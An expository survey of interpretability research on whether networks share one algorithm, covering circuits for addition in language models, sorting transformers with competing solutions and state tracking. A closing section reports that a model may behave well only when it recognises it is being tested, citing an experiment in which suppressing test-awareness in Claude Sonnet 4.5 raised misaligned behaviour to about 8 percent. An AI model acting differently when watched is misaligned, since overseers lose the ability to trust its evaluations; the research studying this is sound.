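*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used a copying task in which the model is given a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C again, and should continue with D. The researchers drew the words from four frequency ranges, from rarer to very common, and added a mixed sample. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. In the largest model, two circuits from different frequency ranges shared on average 37 percent of their combined connections. Two circuits from the same range shared only slightly more, 39 percent, so most of the variation came from the search itself.

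The circuits differed much less in what they did. Adding the connections found for only one condition to the common core improved accuracy on other conditions 81 to 97 percent as much as on that one. When the researchers swapped internal states between runs with words from different frequency ranges, the output of the four larger models followed the swapped state at least 94 percent of the time. They concluded that the different circuits carried out the same computation.

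The transformers with two cues were a test of whether the method could detect two computations. In these transformers, circuits for the same cue shared 79 percent of their connections, compared with 21 percent for circuits for different cues. The connections specific to one cue did not help with the other. This makes it less likely that the method failed to detect separate computations in the copying task, although a deliberately built example may be easier to detect than a natural one.

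In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) kept the words the same and varied seven of the analyst's choices, such as how to disable a connection and how to score a circuit. Every option came from published work. The model was GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, and its task was to name the recipient. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were responsible and how widely the computation was spread. A company might include this kind of statement in documentation required by the EU's AI Act.

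Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement, produced by 41.1 percent of combinations, attributed the behavior to many components, mainly in early layers. The next most common, at 28.5 percent, attributed it to a few components, mainly in late layers. Some of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. But when Mahale compared only the layers given for circuits of the same size, they still differed 27 percent of the time.

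The median pair of circuits shared only 4 percent of their connections. Mahale also checked whether circuits got the same sentences right. They agreed on about 60 percent of the sentences, which is close to what chance would produce given their accuracy. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale argues that these circuits are therefore not interchangeable versions of one computation.

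This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. About a third of the circuits had just 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and at some sizes accuracy was as low as 51 percent. A circuit that barely does the task can't show that there is a second way to do it. The most accurate circuits were right about 95 percent of the time, so two of them would agree on about 90 percent of sentences by chance, and they agreed on 92 percent. Their few errors fell mostly on different sentences, but this could be because the researcher had disabled different parts of the model, not because the circuits used different algorithms.

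The studies also used different models, tasks and comparisons. Mahale compared right and wrong answers, whereas *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also swapped internal states. A preregistered replication of Mahale's study on a Pythia model had not yet been run when the paper appeared. Neither result supports treating one extracted circuit as the explanation of a model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends extracting a circuit at least three times, keeping the connections that appear in most of the results, and testing each circuit on the others' inputs. Mahale recommends that analysts list the defensible choices and report how many lead to the same statement.

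Given these findings, adding an entry to a catalog requires more evidence. A circuit with new connections is worth investigating, but it counts as a new algorithm only if further tests show that it computes the answer differently.

### What licenses "could", "probably does" and "does"

The evidence needed depends on how strong the claim is. For a new S₅ network with 128 hidden units, the standards might look like this:

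| Claim | Evidence needed | Example: the ρ-set account |
|---|---|---|
| The network could work this way | A trained or constructed network of the same type and size does the task this way | Other networks with 128 units fit the account |
| It probably works this way | Most networks trained in the same way do so, or a test on this network raises the odds well above even | The 55 percent share alone barely qualifies |
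| It works this way | This network passes a test that both listed and unlisted alternatives would very probably fail | A tight accuracy proof |

Anyone who claims that a network could use a listed solution should state whether that solution came from training or from constructed weights. Even this weak claim can be false if the network is too small. For example, a network with 128 units is too small for a full ρ-set circuit for the six-row irrep.

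The claim that a network probably uses a listed solution depends on which networks it is compared with. The claim should state how many networks researchers examined, how those networks were trained and what share used the solution. If the new network differs from them in architecture or training, the share is at best a rough guide, even for a feature found in every network examined.

Claiming that a network does use a listed solution requires evidence from the network itself. The claim should specify the inputs it covers, the type of map used in the tests and the level of detail. It can hold even if the algorithm is present in several places or can be described in more than one way. For example, the matrix entries and cosets that earlier teams found on S₅ both follow from the ρ-set formula, so they are not alternatives to it.

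If two incompatible algorithms pass all the tests, the evidence supports only what they have in common. For example, the disc in the published network with ordinary attention doesn't show how the network doubles the angle, so each known method that would work there is only a possible explanation until someone tests it.

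## Addition in large language models: carrying a listed solution over

A large language model learns to add while learning to predict the next piece of text in a huge and varied collection of writing, rather than by training on addition alone. Shares such as the 55 percent for S₅ networks therefore give no starting probability for how it adds. Researchers have had to examine the models' internals, and their accounts of how the models compute sums like 36 + 59 differ.

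Parts of an ordinary sum start again at 0, as numbers on a clock face do, although the whole sum does not. The last digit of 36 + 59 is 6 + 9 modulo 10, which is 5, and the last two digits of any sum are the sum modulo 100. A listed algorithm for modular addition could therefore supply part of the answer.

Listed solutions can carry over when the setting changes slightly, though a general language model is a much larger change. *Assign and Add* (2026) examines a small transformer whose task combined modular addition with other steps. The input to one of its hidden units almost perfectly matched the wave that Gromov's construction predicts for frequency 11. This match is suggestive, but Gromov's algorithm also requires particular output weights, which the comparison leaves out.

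### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models with 6 to 8 billion weights: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent, respectively, of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 right. Kantamneni and Tegmark worked out how the models represent numbers by studying the models, but they took the clock, their hypothesis about how the models add, from the catalog.

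Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's internal state for a number is close to a combination of nine quantities. One is the number itself, which gives a straight line. The other eight are a sine and a cosine for each of four circles, on which the numbers return to the same point after 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. They call the whole shape a generalized helix because a circle combined with a steady rise makes a spiral.

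For 36 + 59, the circle with period 2 gives an odd answer, the one with period 5 gives a multiple of 5, the one with period 10 gives a last digit of 5, and the one with period 100 gives 95. The circle with period 100 alone would separate neighboring numbers poorly, as a single circle does in the small networks. The other circles help separate them. On the circle with period 2, for example, 94 and 96 score −1 if 95 scores 1.

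To test the helix, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number. They then replaced the state for that number with the helix's approximation of the state for the original number, and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. At the best layer, the actual state raised it by 8.34 on average and the helix by 7.21. A polynomial with nine terms raised it by only 3.09, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect. These results are strong evidence that GPT-J uses the helix for addition. The model probably represents more about numbers than the helix captures, because a general-purpose summary of the same size did better on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5.

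According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two numbers to the end of the prompt. The hidden units of layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into logits. GPT-J could complete 80 percent of the prompts with about 1 percent of its hidden units. When the researchers replaced the inputs to those units with fitted lines and waves, the model kept about 75 percent of its performance.

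Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the computation that turns the two helices for the addends into one for the sum. They suspect that the model multiplies sines and cosines, as the clock does. But a helix for the sum would also appear if the model doubled the angle of a midpoint, as the pizza does, so the evidence for circles is much stronger than the evidence for the clock. They mention the pizza as a reason for caution and allow that the clock may be one of several methods working together. The helix for the sum also accounted for less of the behavior of Llama, the most accurate of the three models. The one rival procedure they considered was adding along the straight line, and preliminary results suggested that noise would make GPT-J much less accurate if it added this way.

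### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and the versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion weights. They used interchange interventions to find which parts of a model affect the answer, then examined the most important hidden units, without looking for a listed algorithm. In the smaller Llama, they examined 200 units per layer, about 1.5 percent of the layer's units, in 16 layers for each of the four arithmetic operations.

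Many of these units respond to a simple pattern. One is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, these include the right answer, 158, but also wrong answers close to it. Other units respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Nikankin and colleagues call each pattern a heuristic and conclude that the model answers by adding up many of them, a "bag of heuristics".

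A program assigned 91 percent of the important units to at least one type of heuristic. It required only a 60 percent overlap between the problems that activated a unit and those the heuristic predicted, so a unit could count even if its activity differed from the heuristic's predictions fairly often. Ablation provided stronger evidence when removing all units of one type lowered accuracy on the problems that heuristic covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, and lowered accuracy less on other problems. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing a model's arithmetic units left many of its other abilities comparatively intact.

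Nikankin and colleagues also report that the circuit accounts for 96 percent of the model's performance. They held the rest of the model at its average activity and measured performance by the logit of the right answer, on problems the model already solves. The result shows that they found the right parts of the model, but not that the heuristics fully describe what those parts do.

The researchers considered two rival explanations, memorization and a general algorithm. They argue against the second partly because the model makes mistakes. On average, the problems it got wrong matched more heuristic units than the ones it got right, but the units gave the right answer slightly less support. A noisy clock would fail in the same way, so the errors don't rule it out. Although the researchers started from the network, they still relied on a list, which they drew up from patterns they could recognize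 by eye. They acknowledge that this choice reflects human ideas of what a rule looks like.

### Rough size and last digit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. As Queloz and Beckmann (2026) describe it in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, one path estimates that the answer is near 92, while another uses only the 6 and the 9 to work out that it ends in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

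This work also began from the network. The researchers trained a second network to reproduce the first one's computation with units that are easier to interpret, then traced which of those units contributed to the answer. Whatever the second network fails to reproduce goes into error terms that nobody can interpret. Each trace also covers only a single prompt, so it doesn't show what share of all sums the model handles this way.

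Later studies found similar parts in other models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) takes the features found in Claude as its list and uses 10,000 sums to look for them in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Some individual hidden units track the last digit of the sum and others track the tens digit, and both kinds contribute to the output. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that separate groups of hidden units independently produce the digits in different positions, and presents this as evidence of a structured process that goes beyond heuristics. A list drawn from one large model may therefore be a better guide to another than a list drawn from small networks, though two models are a small sample.

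### Months without a circle of twelve

The fairest test of the catalog is a task that requires a large model to add modulo some number. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The answer is February, the second month, because 8 + 6 equals 2 modulo 12. Earlier work had shown that the model arranges the months in a circle, so the catalog suggests the hypothesis that the model adds by moving around that circle.

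Feucht and colleagues tested this against a different procedure, in which the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. They found that the model uses the second procedure and does the same for weekdays and hours.

They used interchange interventions with linear maps to locate the addition. The month and the number of months to add are both available at the end of the prompt just before the hidden units of layer 18, and the answer is available just after them. But a circle of months for the answer doesn't appear at that position until layers 22 to 25, too late to be used for the addition.

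The most telling experiment copied internal states from questions about months into ordinary sums. On a circle of twelve, 9 and 21 are the same point, because both stand for September. If the model had already gone round the circle, the copied state would be the same for both. Instead, the two kinds of question led to different numbers. The state for six months after August made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. Counting answers that were 100 too high, the model gave the predicted number in more than 60 percent of cases and never gave a month. Copying the state from 6 + 8 into a question about months produced February. At least 40 percent of these reverse transfers gave the predicted result for months, weekdays and hours alike.

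The experiment also showed where some of the model's mistakes arose. Llama answered 82 percent of the month questions correctly when it had to add twelve months or fewer. On questions it got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, the copied state still gave the right sum 63 percent of the time. In those cases, the mistake came from converting the sum, such as 30, into a month.

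Only 28 hidden units in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of the layer, account for most of that layer's effect on addition. Setting them to zero lowered the accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent, while setting all the other units in the layer to zero lowered it only to 86 percent. The 28 units fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within a group, each unit contributes an arrow in a fixed direction, and the arrows add up to one that points at the answer's angle, much as in the small networks that Yip and colleagues studied. Removing the two units with period 2 shifted probability to neighboring answers of the opposite parity.

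Unlike those in most of the small networks, each of these hidden units computes two weighted sums, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results. Such a unit could compute the products in the clock's formula without attention. In problems about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 units take the starting point from one weighted sum and the amount to add from the other. In ordinary addition, however, all 28 mix both numbers in both sums, so they match the formula only partly.

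Llama still gets 24 percent of sums right without these 28 units, so Queloz and Beckmann's claim that it performs all kinds of addition in them is too strong. When only the 28 units were active in that layer, most of the lost accuracy was on sums of two large numbers, and Feucht and colleagues think they may have missed units with long periods. They also did not determine how later layers convert the sum into a month, and they studied only one model.

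### Waves are weak evidence

Finding waves in how a model represents numbers is not enough to conclude that it uses a listed algorithm. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every trained language model examined, and also in a simple count of how often each number occurs in ordinary text, which involves no model.

Fu and colleagues then trained several kinds of network, each with about 300 million weights, on the same text, and tested whether a simple classifier could read a number's remainder from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85 for remainders after division by 10. An LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one step at a time, stayed at chance, although its wave with period 10 was stronger than the transformer's. They proved that such waves are necessary but not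 sufficient for reading off remainders this way, because numbers with the same remainder can differ so much in other respects that groups with different remainders overlap.

In GPT-J and Llama, then, the waves themselves count for little, and the case for circles rests on the interventions.

Fu and colleagues also trained models only on addition and varied how the answer was split into tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. When the answer took several tokens of three digits each, the model had to compute sums modulo 1,000 and developed circles. When the answer was a single token, several strategies worked, and the representation depended on the method used to adjust the weights. Even in models that only add, how the answer is split into tokens can affect which catalog entries are likely.

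### Carrying

Longer sums require carrying, a step that the catalog for modular addition lacks. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer one digit at a time from the left, so it needs the carry from columns whose digits it hasn't written yet.

A shorter example is 123 + 392 + 136. The hundreds column adds up to 5, the tens column to 14 and the ones column to 11. In units of the hundreds column, the two columns on the right are worth

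14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

Rounding this down gives a carry of 1, so the hundreds digit is 5 + 1 = 6. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates this quantity with some random error and then rounds it down. If the true value is 0.98, a small error can push the estimate past 1, making the digit one too high. This fits the wrong answers they observed, which are mostly off by one and most common when the value is close to a whole number.

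The account started from the network's internal states, mainly in the final layer, and it explains the errors better than it explains the addition within each column. The network could add within columns using circles, heuristics or some other method, and the account would be compatible with any of these. The question does not arise in modular addition, because it keeps only the remainder.

### Rivals or parts of a mixture

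*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier work into two camps, one that finds algorithms in language models and one that finds heuristics. Different models can't explain the split, because both Kantamneni and Tegmark and Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. To a large extent, the camps are describing the same hidden units in different terms:

| Account | A unit that responds to sums ending in 5 | A unit that responds to sums between 90 and 99 |
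|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | A wave with period 10 | A wave with period 100, perhaps with the straight line |
| Nikankin and colleagues | A heuristic about the result's remainder | A heuristic about the result's range |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, as described by Queloz and Beckmann | Part of the path for the last digit | Part of the path for rough size |
| Feucht and colleagues | One of the group with period 10 | One of the group with period 100 |

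The descriptions still make some different predictions. A unit that follows a pure wave with period 10 and peaks at sums ending in 5 should respond 81 percent as strongly to sums ending in 4 or 6, whereas a strict rule would exclude them. A unit that responds to results from 150 to 180 but not from 50 to 80 can't rely on circles that repeat every 100 steps or sooner, so it needs the straight line or a longer wave. Nikankin and colleagues therefore have reason to say that waves are only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark recovered 75 percent with fitted lines and waves, so the mechanism may also have other parts.

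The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues deny that there is one, because no single unit carries out a complete method and the heuristics work in no particular order. But the small networks also add up contributions from many units that each favor a range of answers, and researchers call that an algorithm because a formula describes how the contributions fit together. Feucht and colleagues found such an arrangement for 28 units in one layer of Llama, but nobody has shown that it extends to the thousands of units that Nikankin and colleagues labeled. For now, the best-supported reading is a mixture of complementary parts, some of them organized as circles.

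### What carries over

The catalog's broad entry, that a network combines several circles with different periods, has carried over to at least GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B, and interventions support it in both models. The narrower claim that they use the clock algorithm remains a how-possibly explanation. The specific prediction that Llama uses a circle of twelve for months is false.

The circles also differ. In small networks trained on addition modulo a prime, the frequencies vary with the random seed. In the large models, the main periods are 2, 5, 10 and their multiples, which match the decimal system. A list of solutions from small networks would not have been enough to predict these periods, although someone who also knew the training text might have done so.

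Llama's method for months, adding first and converting afterwards, reuses ordinary addition. A small network trained only on addition modulo 12 has no ordinary addition to reuse, so training it from more seeds would probably not have revealed this method. The catalog also lacks estimating a rough size and predicting a carry, because the small networks' task requires neither. When researchers apply a catalog from a narrow task to a general model, they should therefore give more weight to the possibility of an unlisted solution than results on small networks suggest, especially one that uses the model's other abilities.

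The catalog was still useful here because it gave Feucht and colleagues a specific rival explanation to test. If the model used a circle of twelve, 9 and 21 should look the same inside it. Testing this prediction let them reject that explanation, even though the model does arrange months in a circle. Their own answer now needs to be tested in other models. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma 2 9B, for example, reads each digit as a separate token, so it needs further steps to combine the digits into a number before any of these accounts could apply.

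## Safety value: solutions that agree in training and differ on new inputs

A network that adds modulo 59 has only 3,481 possible input pairs, so researchers can test them all. Most AI systems receive inputs that nobody has tested, and two networks with equal test scores may handle those inputs differently. That possibility is the main argument that catalogs are useful for safety. Someone who knows which solutions training can produce, and on which inputs each one fails, knows what to check before relying on a network.

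The safety argument depends on solutions that score equally well in training but differ on new inputs, and researchers have found some in small tasks other than addition. The clock and the pizza are weaker examples. A network using either one can get every sum right, so the difference between them has little direct safety value for addition itself. It might matter if someone later compressed the network or added noise to it, because the pizza leaves less room for error on some pairs of numbers.

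### Two ways to sort a list

Sorting is the clearest case. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues trained small transformers to sort lists of distinct whole numbers from smallest to largest. In most experiments, the lists had 16 numbers drawn at random from a fixed range, such as 1 to 256. Each transformer had two attention layers with one head each, although one layer is enough for this task.

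The network writes one number at a time. After writing 7, it has to find the smallest number in the list that is larger than 7. If that number is 12, the gap is 5.

All the networks learned to sort 16 numbers perfectly. Gatmiry and colleagues then removed the second attention layer from each one. Some networks still sorted perfectly, while the accuracy of the others fell to about zero, with almost none in between. Removing only the first attention layer made every network fail at sorting. The researchers call the solution that doesn't need the second attention layer single-stage and the other two-stage. The order of the training data was the same in every run, so only the random starting weights determined which solution a network learned.

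The two-stage networks still sorted lists of more than 16 numbers almost perfectly, up to the longest list the range allows, but the single-stage networks did not.

In a single-stage network, attention usually gives the most weight to the correct next number, but it also gives some to a few larger ones. On average, about 3.6 numbers receive more than 4 percent of the weight. The network can be right even when attention gives the most weight to a wrong number, so the rest of the network apparently picks the answer from these few numbers.

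In a two-stage network, the first attention layer mostly handles numbers that are close together, and the second mostly handles larger gaps. At typical gaps, the second layer gives the most weight to the correct number about 99.5 percent of the time, compared with about 86 percent for the first.

The first layer also seems to help the second by setting an upper limit on where to search. In one experiment, the last number written was 250, and the researchers forced the first layer to attend to a larger number. The second layer then usually attended to a number between the two. That number rose with the limit but leveled off at about 300. A narrow search range makes the second layer's task easier because it only has to tell a few nearby numbers apart.

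### Why consecutive integers expose the single-stage solution

Single-stage networks that perfectly sort random lists of 16 numbers fail on a shuffled run of consecutive integers, such as 40 to 55. Every gap in such a run is 1, so the numbers that could receive attention are as close together as possible. Two-stage networks sort these runs correctly.

Random tests would almost never reveal the problem. If the numbers come from 1 to 256, only about one in 4 × 10²² lists of 16 numbers is a run of consecutive integers, and a training run used about 246 million lists. A researcher who knows about the weakness can detect it with a few lists.

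The weakness matters for longer lists because they draw more numbers from the same range. If N is the largest possible number and K is the length of the list, the average gap is

(N + 1) / (K + 1)

For N = 256, this is about 15 for a list of 16 numbers and 2 for a list of 128. A list of 256 must contain every number in the range, so every gap is 1, which practically never happens in training.

Training on longer lists makes networks better at small gaps but worse at large ones. On runs of consecutive integers, single-stage networks trained on lists of 32 got 89 percent of the numbers right, and those trained on lists of 64 got them all right. But large gaps are rare in long lists. Every network failed abruptly above some gap size, and this limit was lower for networks trained on longer lists.

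### When the simpler solution does better

In sorting, the solution that uses less of the network is the one that fails on new inputs. Many researchers expect training to favor simple solutions and expect simple solutions to hold up better on new inputs, and sorting is a counterexample to the second expectation. It would still be wrong to prefer the more complex solution as a rule.

Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same kind of network to output the smallest number in a list of 16, drawn from 1 to 4,096 with repeats allowed. Some networks again ignored the second attention layer and others needed it, but this time the ones that ignored it did better on longer lists.

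The two-stage networks had trouble when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer lists. The single-stage networks handled crowding better but were worse with repeated numbers. The researchers suggest that repeats are difficult because attention weights are proportional to e raised to the power of a score. Suppose the minimum has score a₁ and each of n copies of the next smallest number has score a₂. The minimum gets more weight than all the copies together only if

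e^a₁ > n · e^a₂, which means a₁ − a₂ > ln n

Two copies require a difference of 0.7 between the scores, and 20 copies require 3.0. A second attention layer may help the network make such sharp distinctions. Repeats also become more common in longer lists, so this account explains the result only if crowding does more damage than repeats, which is still unknown.

Whether a solution is safe to rely on therefore depends on what will change after training. Knowing that a network is single-stage helps little in judging its safety unless one also knows the task and which rare inputs are about to become common.

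A third task was paying an amount in coins by repeatedly subtracting the largest coin that fits. The networks relied on the second attention layer to varying degrees rather than forming two clear groups. Those that relied on it more tended to do better with larger sets of coins, though the link was weaker than in sorting.

### Long sequences of reorderings

The same kind of split appears in networks that started out as language models. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models on sequences of up to 100 reorderings of three or five objects. After each reordering, the model had to give the objects' current order. Many other tasks that involve tracking a changing situation, such as following the steps of a simple machine, reduce to this one when there are at least five objects.

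Before looking inside the models, Li and colleagues listed four possible algorithms and worked out what each would look like internally. One relies on parity, which is whether a reordering takes an even or an odd number of swaps.

| Algorithm | How it combines the reorderings | What a simple classifier could read from the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One more in each layer | The order after one more step with each layer |
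| Parallel | All of them within a fixed number of layers | The order at the same layer for every length |
| Associative | In pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on | The order for sequences twice as long with each layer |
| Parity-associative | Finds the parity early, then works out the rest in pairs | Parity early for every length, and the order as in the associative algorithm |

The associative algorithm works because grouping doesn't affect the result, so abcd is the same as (ab)(cd). Each layer doubles the number of reorderings combined, so seven layers can combine 128.

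The researchers trained classifiers on the models' internal states and copied states from one run into another. The models matched either the associative or the parity-associative pattern, and none matched the sequential or parallel one. The researchers note that matching an algorithm's pattern is necessary but not sufficient for using that algorithm, so these results rule out the sequential and parallel entries more firmly than they establish the other two.

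Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the length of their training sequences, then got worse quickly. Associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than parity-associative models did. Parity-associative models still got the parity right at lengths where they got the exact order wrong, so most of their first errors had the correct parity. An automatic check of parity alone would miss those errors.

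The two kinds also differ early in training. Parity-associative models first learn the parity for the whole sequence and only later the exact order, while associative models learn both together. Li and colleagues could therefore classify a model from its errors alone after 10,000 training steps.

### Seeds that split on longer sums

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested how often such splits occur by training small transformers that differed only in their seeds. The tasks included addition and counting, with 200 seeds per network size for addition and 250 for counting. In the addition task, the answer was written backwards and markers showed which digits belong together. The networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40 digits. In the counting task, they trained on up to 30 steps and were tested on 60.

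At many sizes, the networks formed two groups on the longer inputs, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The probability of success rose fairly gradually with network size. Someone who trained only one network at each size could see a sudden jump instead, if one network fell in the failing group and the next larger one fell in the successful group because of their random seeds.

The two groups were still visible when Zhao and colleagues measured how much probability the network gave to each correct piece of the answer, so they did not result from counting an answer as wrong if one digit was wrong. But this evidence is only about performance, so it doesn't show whether the two groups use different methods or use the same method with different accuracy.

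The study's grammar experiment comes closer to showing that networks learned two different rules. Small language models learned to turn sentences like "My unicorn does move" into questions. The training questions fit both a rule based on sentence structure and one based only on word order. On test sentences where the two rules gave different answers, a network scored 100 percent if it consistently used structure and 0 if it consistently used word order. Most three-layer networks scored around 70 percent, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100 and some scored 0, although all were trained on the same data.

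### Testing where a listed solution is weak

The most direct use of a catalog is to choose test inputs that expose known weaknesses. Sorting networks can be tested on runs of consecutive integers, and minimum-finding networks on lists with many values close to the minimum and lists with many repeats. A network that passes has avoided the known weaknesses, though it may have others.

Testing the sorting networks on longer lists would have revealed the failure without anyone looking inside them. Such testing is enough whenever researchers know how the inputs will change and can produce examples. Knowing a network's solution helps more when they can't anticipate the change or produce examples. The consecutive-integer test uses lists of the same length as in training, so it would reveal the weakness even if nobody had thought of longer lists or had any to try.

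### Choosing among trained networks

If training sometimes produces the better solution, one can train several networks and keep a good one. In one of the sorting experiments, 26 percent of seeds led to the two-stage solution. At that rate, training ten networks gives a 95 percent chance of getting at least one with that solution. Removing the second attention layer from each network is a quick way to identify which ones have it.

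Training from many random seeds is practical when the network is small. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, an addition run took up to six hours on one processor, so 200 seeds took up to 1,200 processor-hours. They describe training many seeds as prohibitively expensive for large models. As a substitute, they made 80 copies of an existing language model with 0.5 billion weights, randomized the top layer of each, and continued training them. When a tenth of the new training data consisted of multiple-choice questions, some copies learned to answer in the required format and others scored close to zero. This suggests that splits can occur in language models, but the copies shared most of their starting weights, so the result is little guide to how much 80 full training runs would differ.

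Developers could spend less on training if they recognized a network's solution early and stopped unwanted runs. The errors of the state-tracking models made early recognition possible. For sorting, Gatmiry and colleagues list early prediction as an open question. Developers might also choose a network by testing it on harder inputs, and would then need a catalog only to decide which inputs are harder.

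### Steering training

The third use is to make the better solution more likely, which needs only one training run if it works reliably. For sorting, a small change to the scale of the starting weights (the standard deviation of the random numbers from which training begins) was enough. With a scale of 0.01 in both layers and numbers from 1 to 128, 26 of 100 seeds led to the two-stage solution. Raising the second layer's scale to 0.013 increased this to all 100 seeds, while raising the first layer's scale to 0.012 reduced it to none.

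Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with larger starting weights learns faster. If the first layer solves the task before the second has learned anything useful, training does little to make the second contribute.

In the state-tracking study, earlier training had a similar influence. Models that first learned to predict only the parity then used the parity-associative algorithm, even those that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Models that first learned to predict the next item in artificial documents with recurring topics always learned the associative algorithm. Documents made of random items had no such effect. Li and colleagues had expected that starting with short sequences and moving to longer ones would favor the associative algorithm, but only two of five models learned it.

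Steering works only if developers know which solution to aim for. A developer who encouraged two-stage solutions for minimum-finding because they worked well for sorting would make the network worse on longer lists. Steering can also produce a poor example of the right type. Some sorting networks with a larger second layer were two-stage according to the ablation test but relied too heavily on that layer and sorted long lists worse than the others. So developers would still have to test a steered network.

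### Labels that predict less than they seem to

The single-stage solution is a reliable warning sign of failure on long lists only in networks with one attention head per layer. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, all the networks in one experiment were single-stage, and all of them sorted longer lists correctly. Networks with one attention layer also succeeded if that layer had two heads.

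The two-stage label is also a limited guide to how well a network sorts longer lists. All the two-stage networks trained on lists of at least 16 numbers could sort the longest lists. With shorter training lists, results varied between networks, and none was perfect. For networks trained on lists of four numbers, the first layer's attention to the input list when the gap was 1 was a better predictor, correlating at 0.77 with accuracy on the longest lists. A catalog that recorded only which layers a network needs would omit this measure.

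Larger networks also add entries to the catalog. Transformers with four attention layers learned four types of solution, which needed the first one, two, three or all four layers. Solutions that needed only the first layer failed on longer lists, as before, and the others succeeded. But the division of work between layers that explained the two-layer networks did not apply neatly to the four-layer ones, and nobody has worked out how the solutions that need three or four layers sort the lists.

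A list can also miss a common solution. Li and colleagues took three of their four algorithms from earlier work but knew of no earlier proposal for the fourth, the parity-associative algorithm. Researchers using only the published list would have had no correct entry for many of their models. Larger models can also combine methods in more ways. Llama, for example, uses ordinary addition to answer questions about months.

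For safety, wrongly clearing a bad network is worse than wrongly suspecting a good one. Researchers who suspect a good network lose some time on extra tests, but if they clear a bad one because it passed every test on the list, they may put it to use. A catalog is therefore better suited to giving reasons for suspicion than to certifying that a network is safe.

### From sorting to a model's aims

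A major worry in AI safety is that a model might behave well in training for the wrong reason. A model could be helpful because training gave it the aims its developers intended, or because helpful behavior scored well whenever someone was checking. The two cases would look alike until the model was in a situation where nobody was checking.

This has the same structure as the sorting case, and the grammar experiment shows that when training data fit two rules, chance can determine which one a model learns. But this case is harder to manage than sorting. People disagree about what a model should do in many situations, whereas everyone agrees on what a sorted list is. Researchers can write down a sorting algorithm and predict what it does with any list, but nobody can describe an aim that exactly. Researchers also don't know in advance how new inputs will differ from the training data, while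 in the sorting case they knew the lists would get longer.

A case from 2025 shows that the reasoning can be useful even without an exact algorithm. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behavior in existing tests had fallen to 0 percent. At least two explanations were possible. The model might have become better behaved or better at recognizing tests.

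Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's internal states for two prompts, one indicating a test and the other a real user. They subtracted this difference while the model ran, which made it treat the tests less like tests. The rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8 percent. This counts against the first explanation, at least as a complete account. However, Google DeepMind notes that it is hard to be sure such an intervention changes only the model's representation of being tested.

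The list of explanations in this case was short and informal, and the researchers didn't need to know how the model recognized a test. Like the sorting researchers, they had two explanations that agreed on the existing tests and an intervention for which those explanations predicted different results.

### The dispute over reverse engineering

Catalogs come from reverse engineering, the attempt to work out a network's method in detail, and researchers disagree about how much it can contribute to safety. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, presents a better understanding of mechanisms as a way to get more assurance about how AI systems will behave. It also argues that the methods need conceptual and practical improvements before they can bring most of the benefits. Its many contributors include Bilal Chughtai and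 Neel Nanda, who led the early studies of group composition and modular addition.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), OpenAI researcher Leo Gao defends the field's most ambitious goal, which is to understand fully how networks work. One of his reasons is that knowing the mechanism helps most when outside behavior can't easily distinguish the possible explanations. Sorting is such a case if researchers can test only with random lists of 16 numbers, but longer lists would distinguish the explanations.

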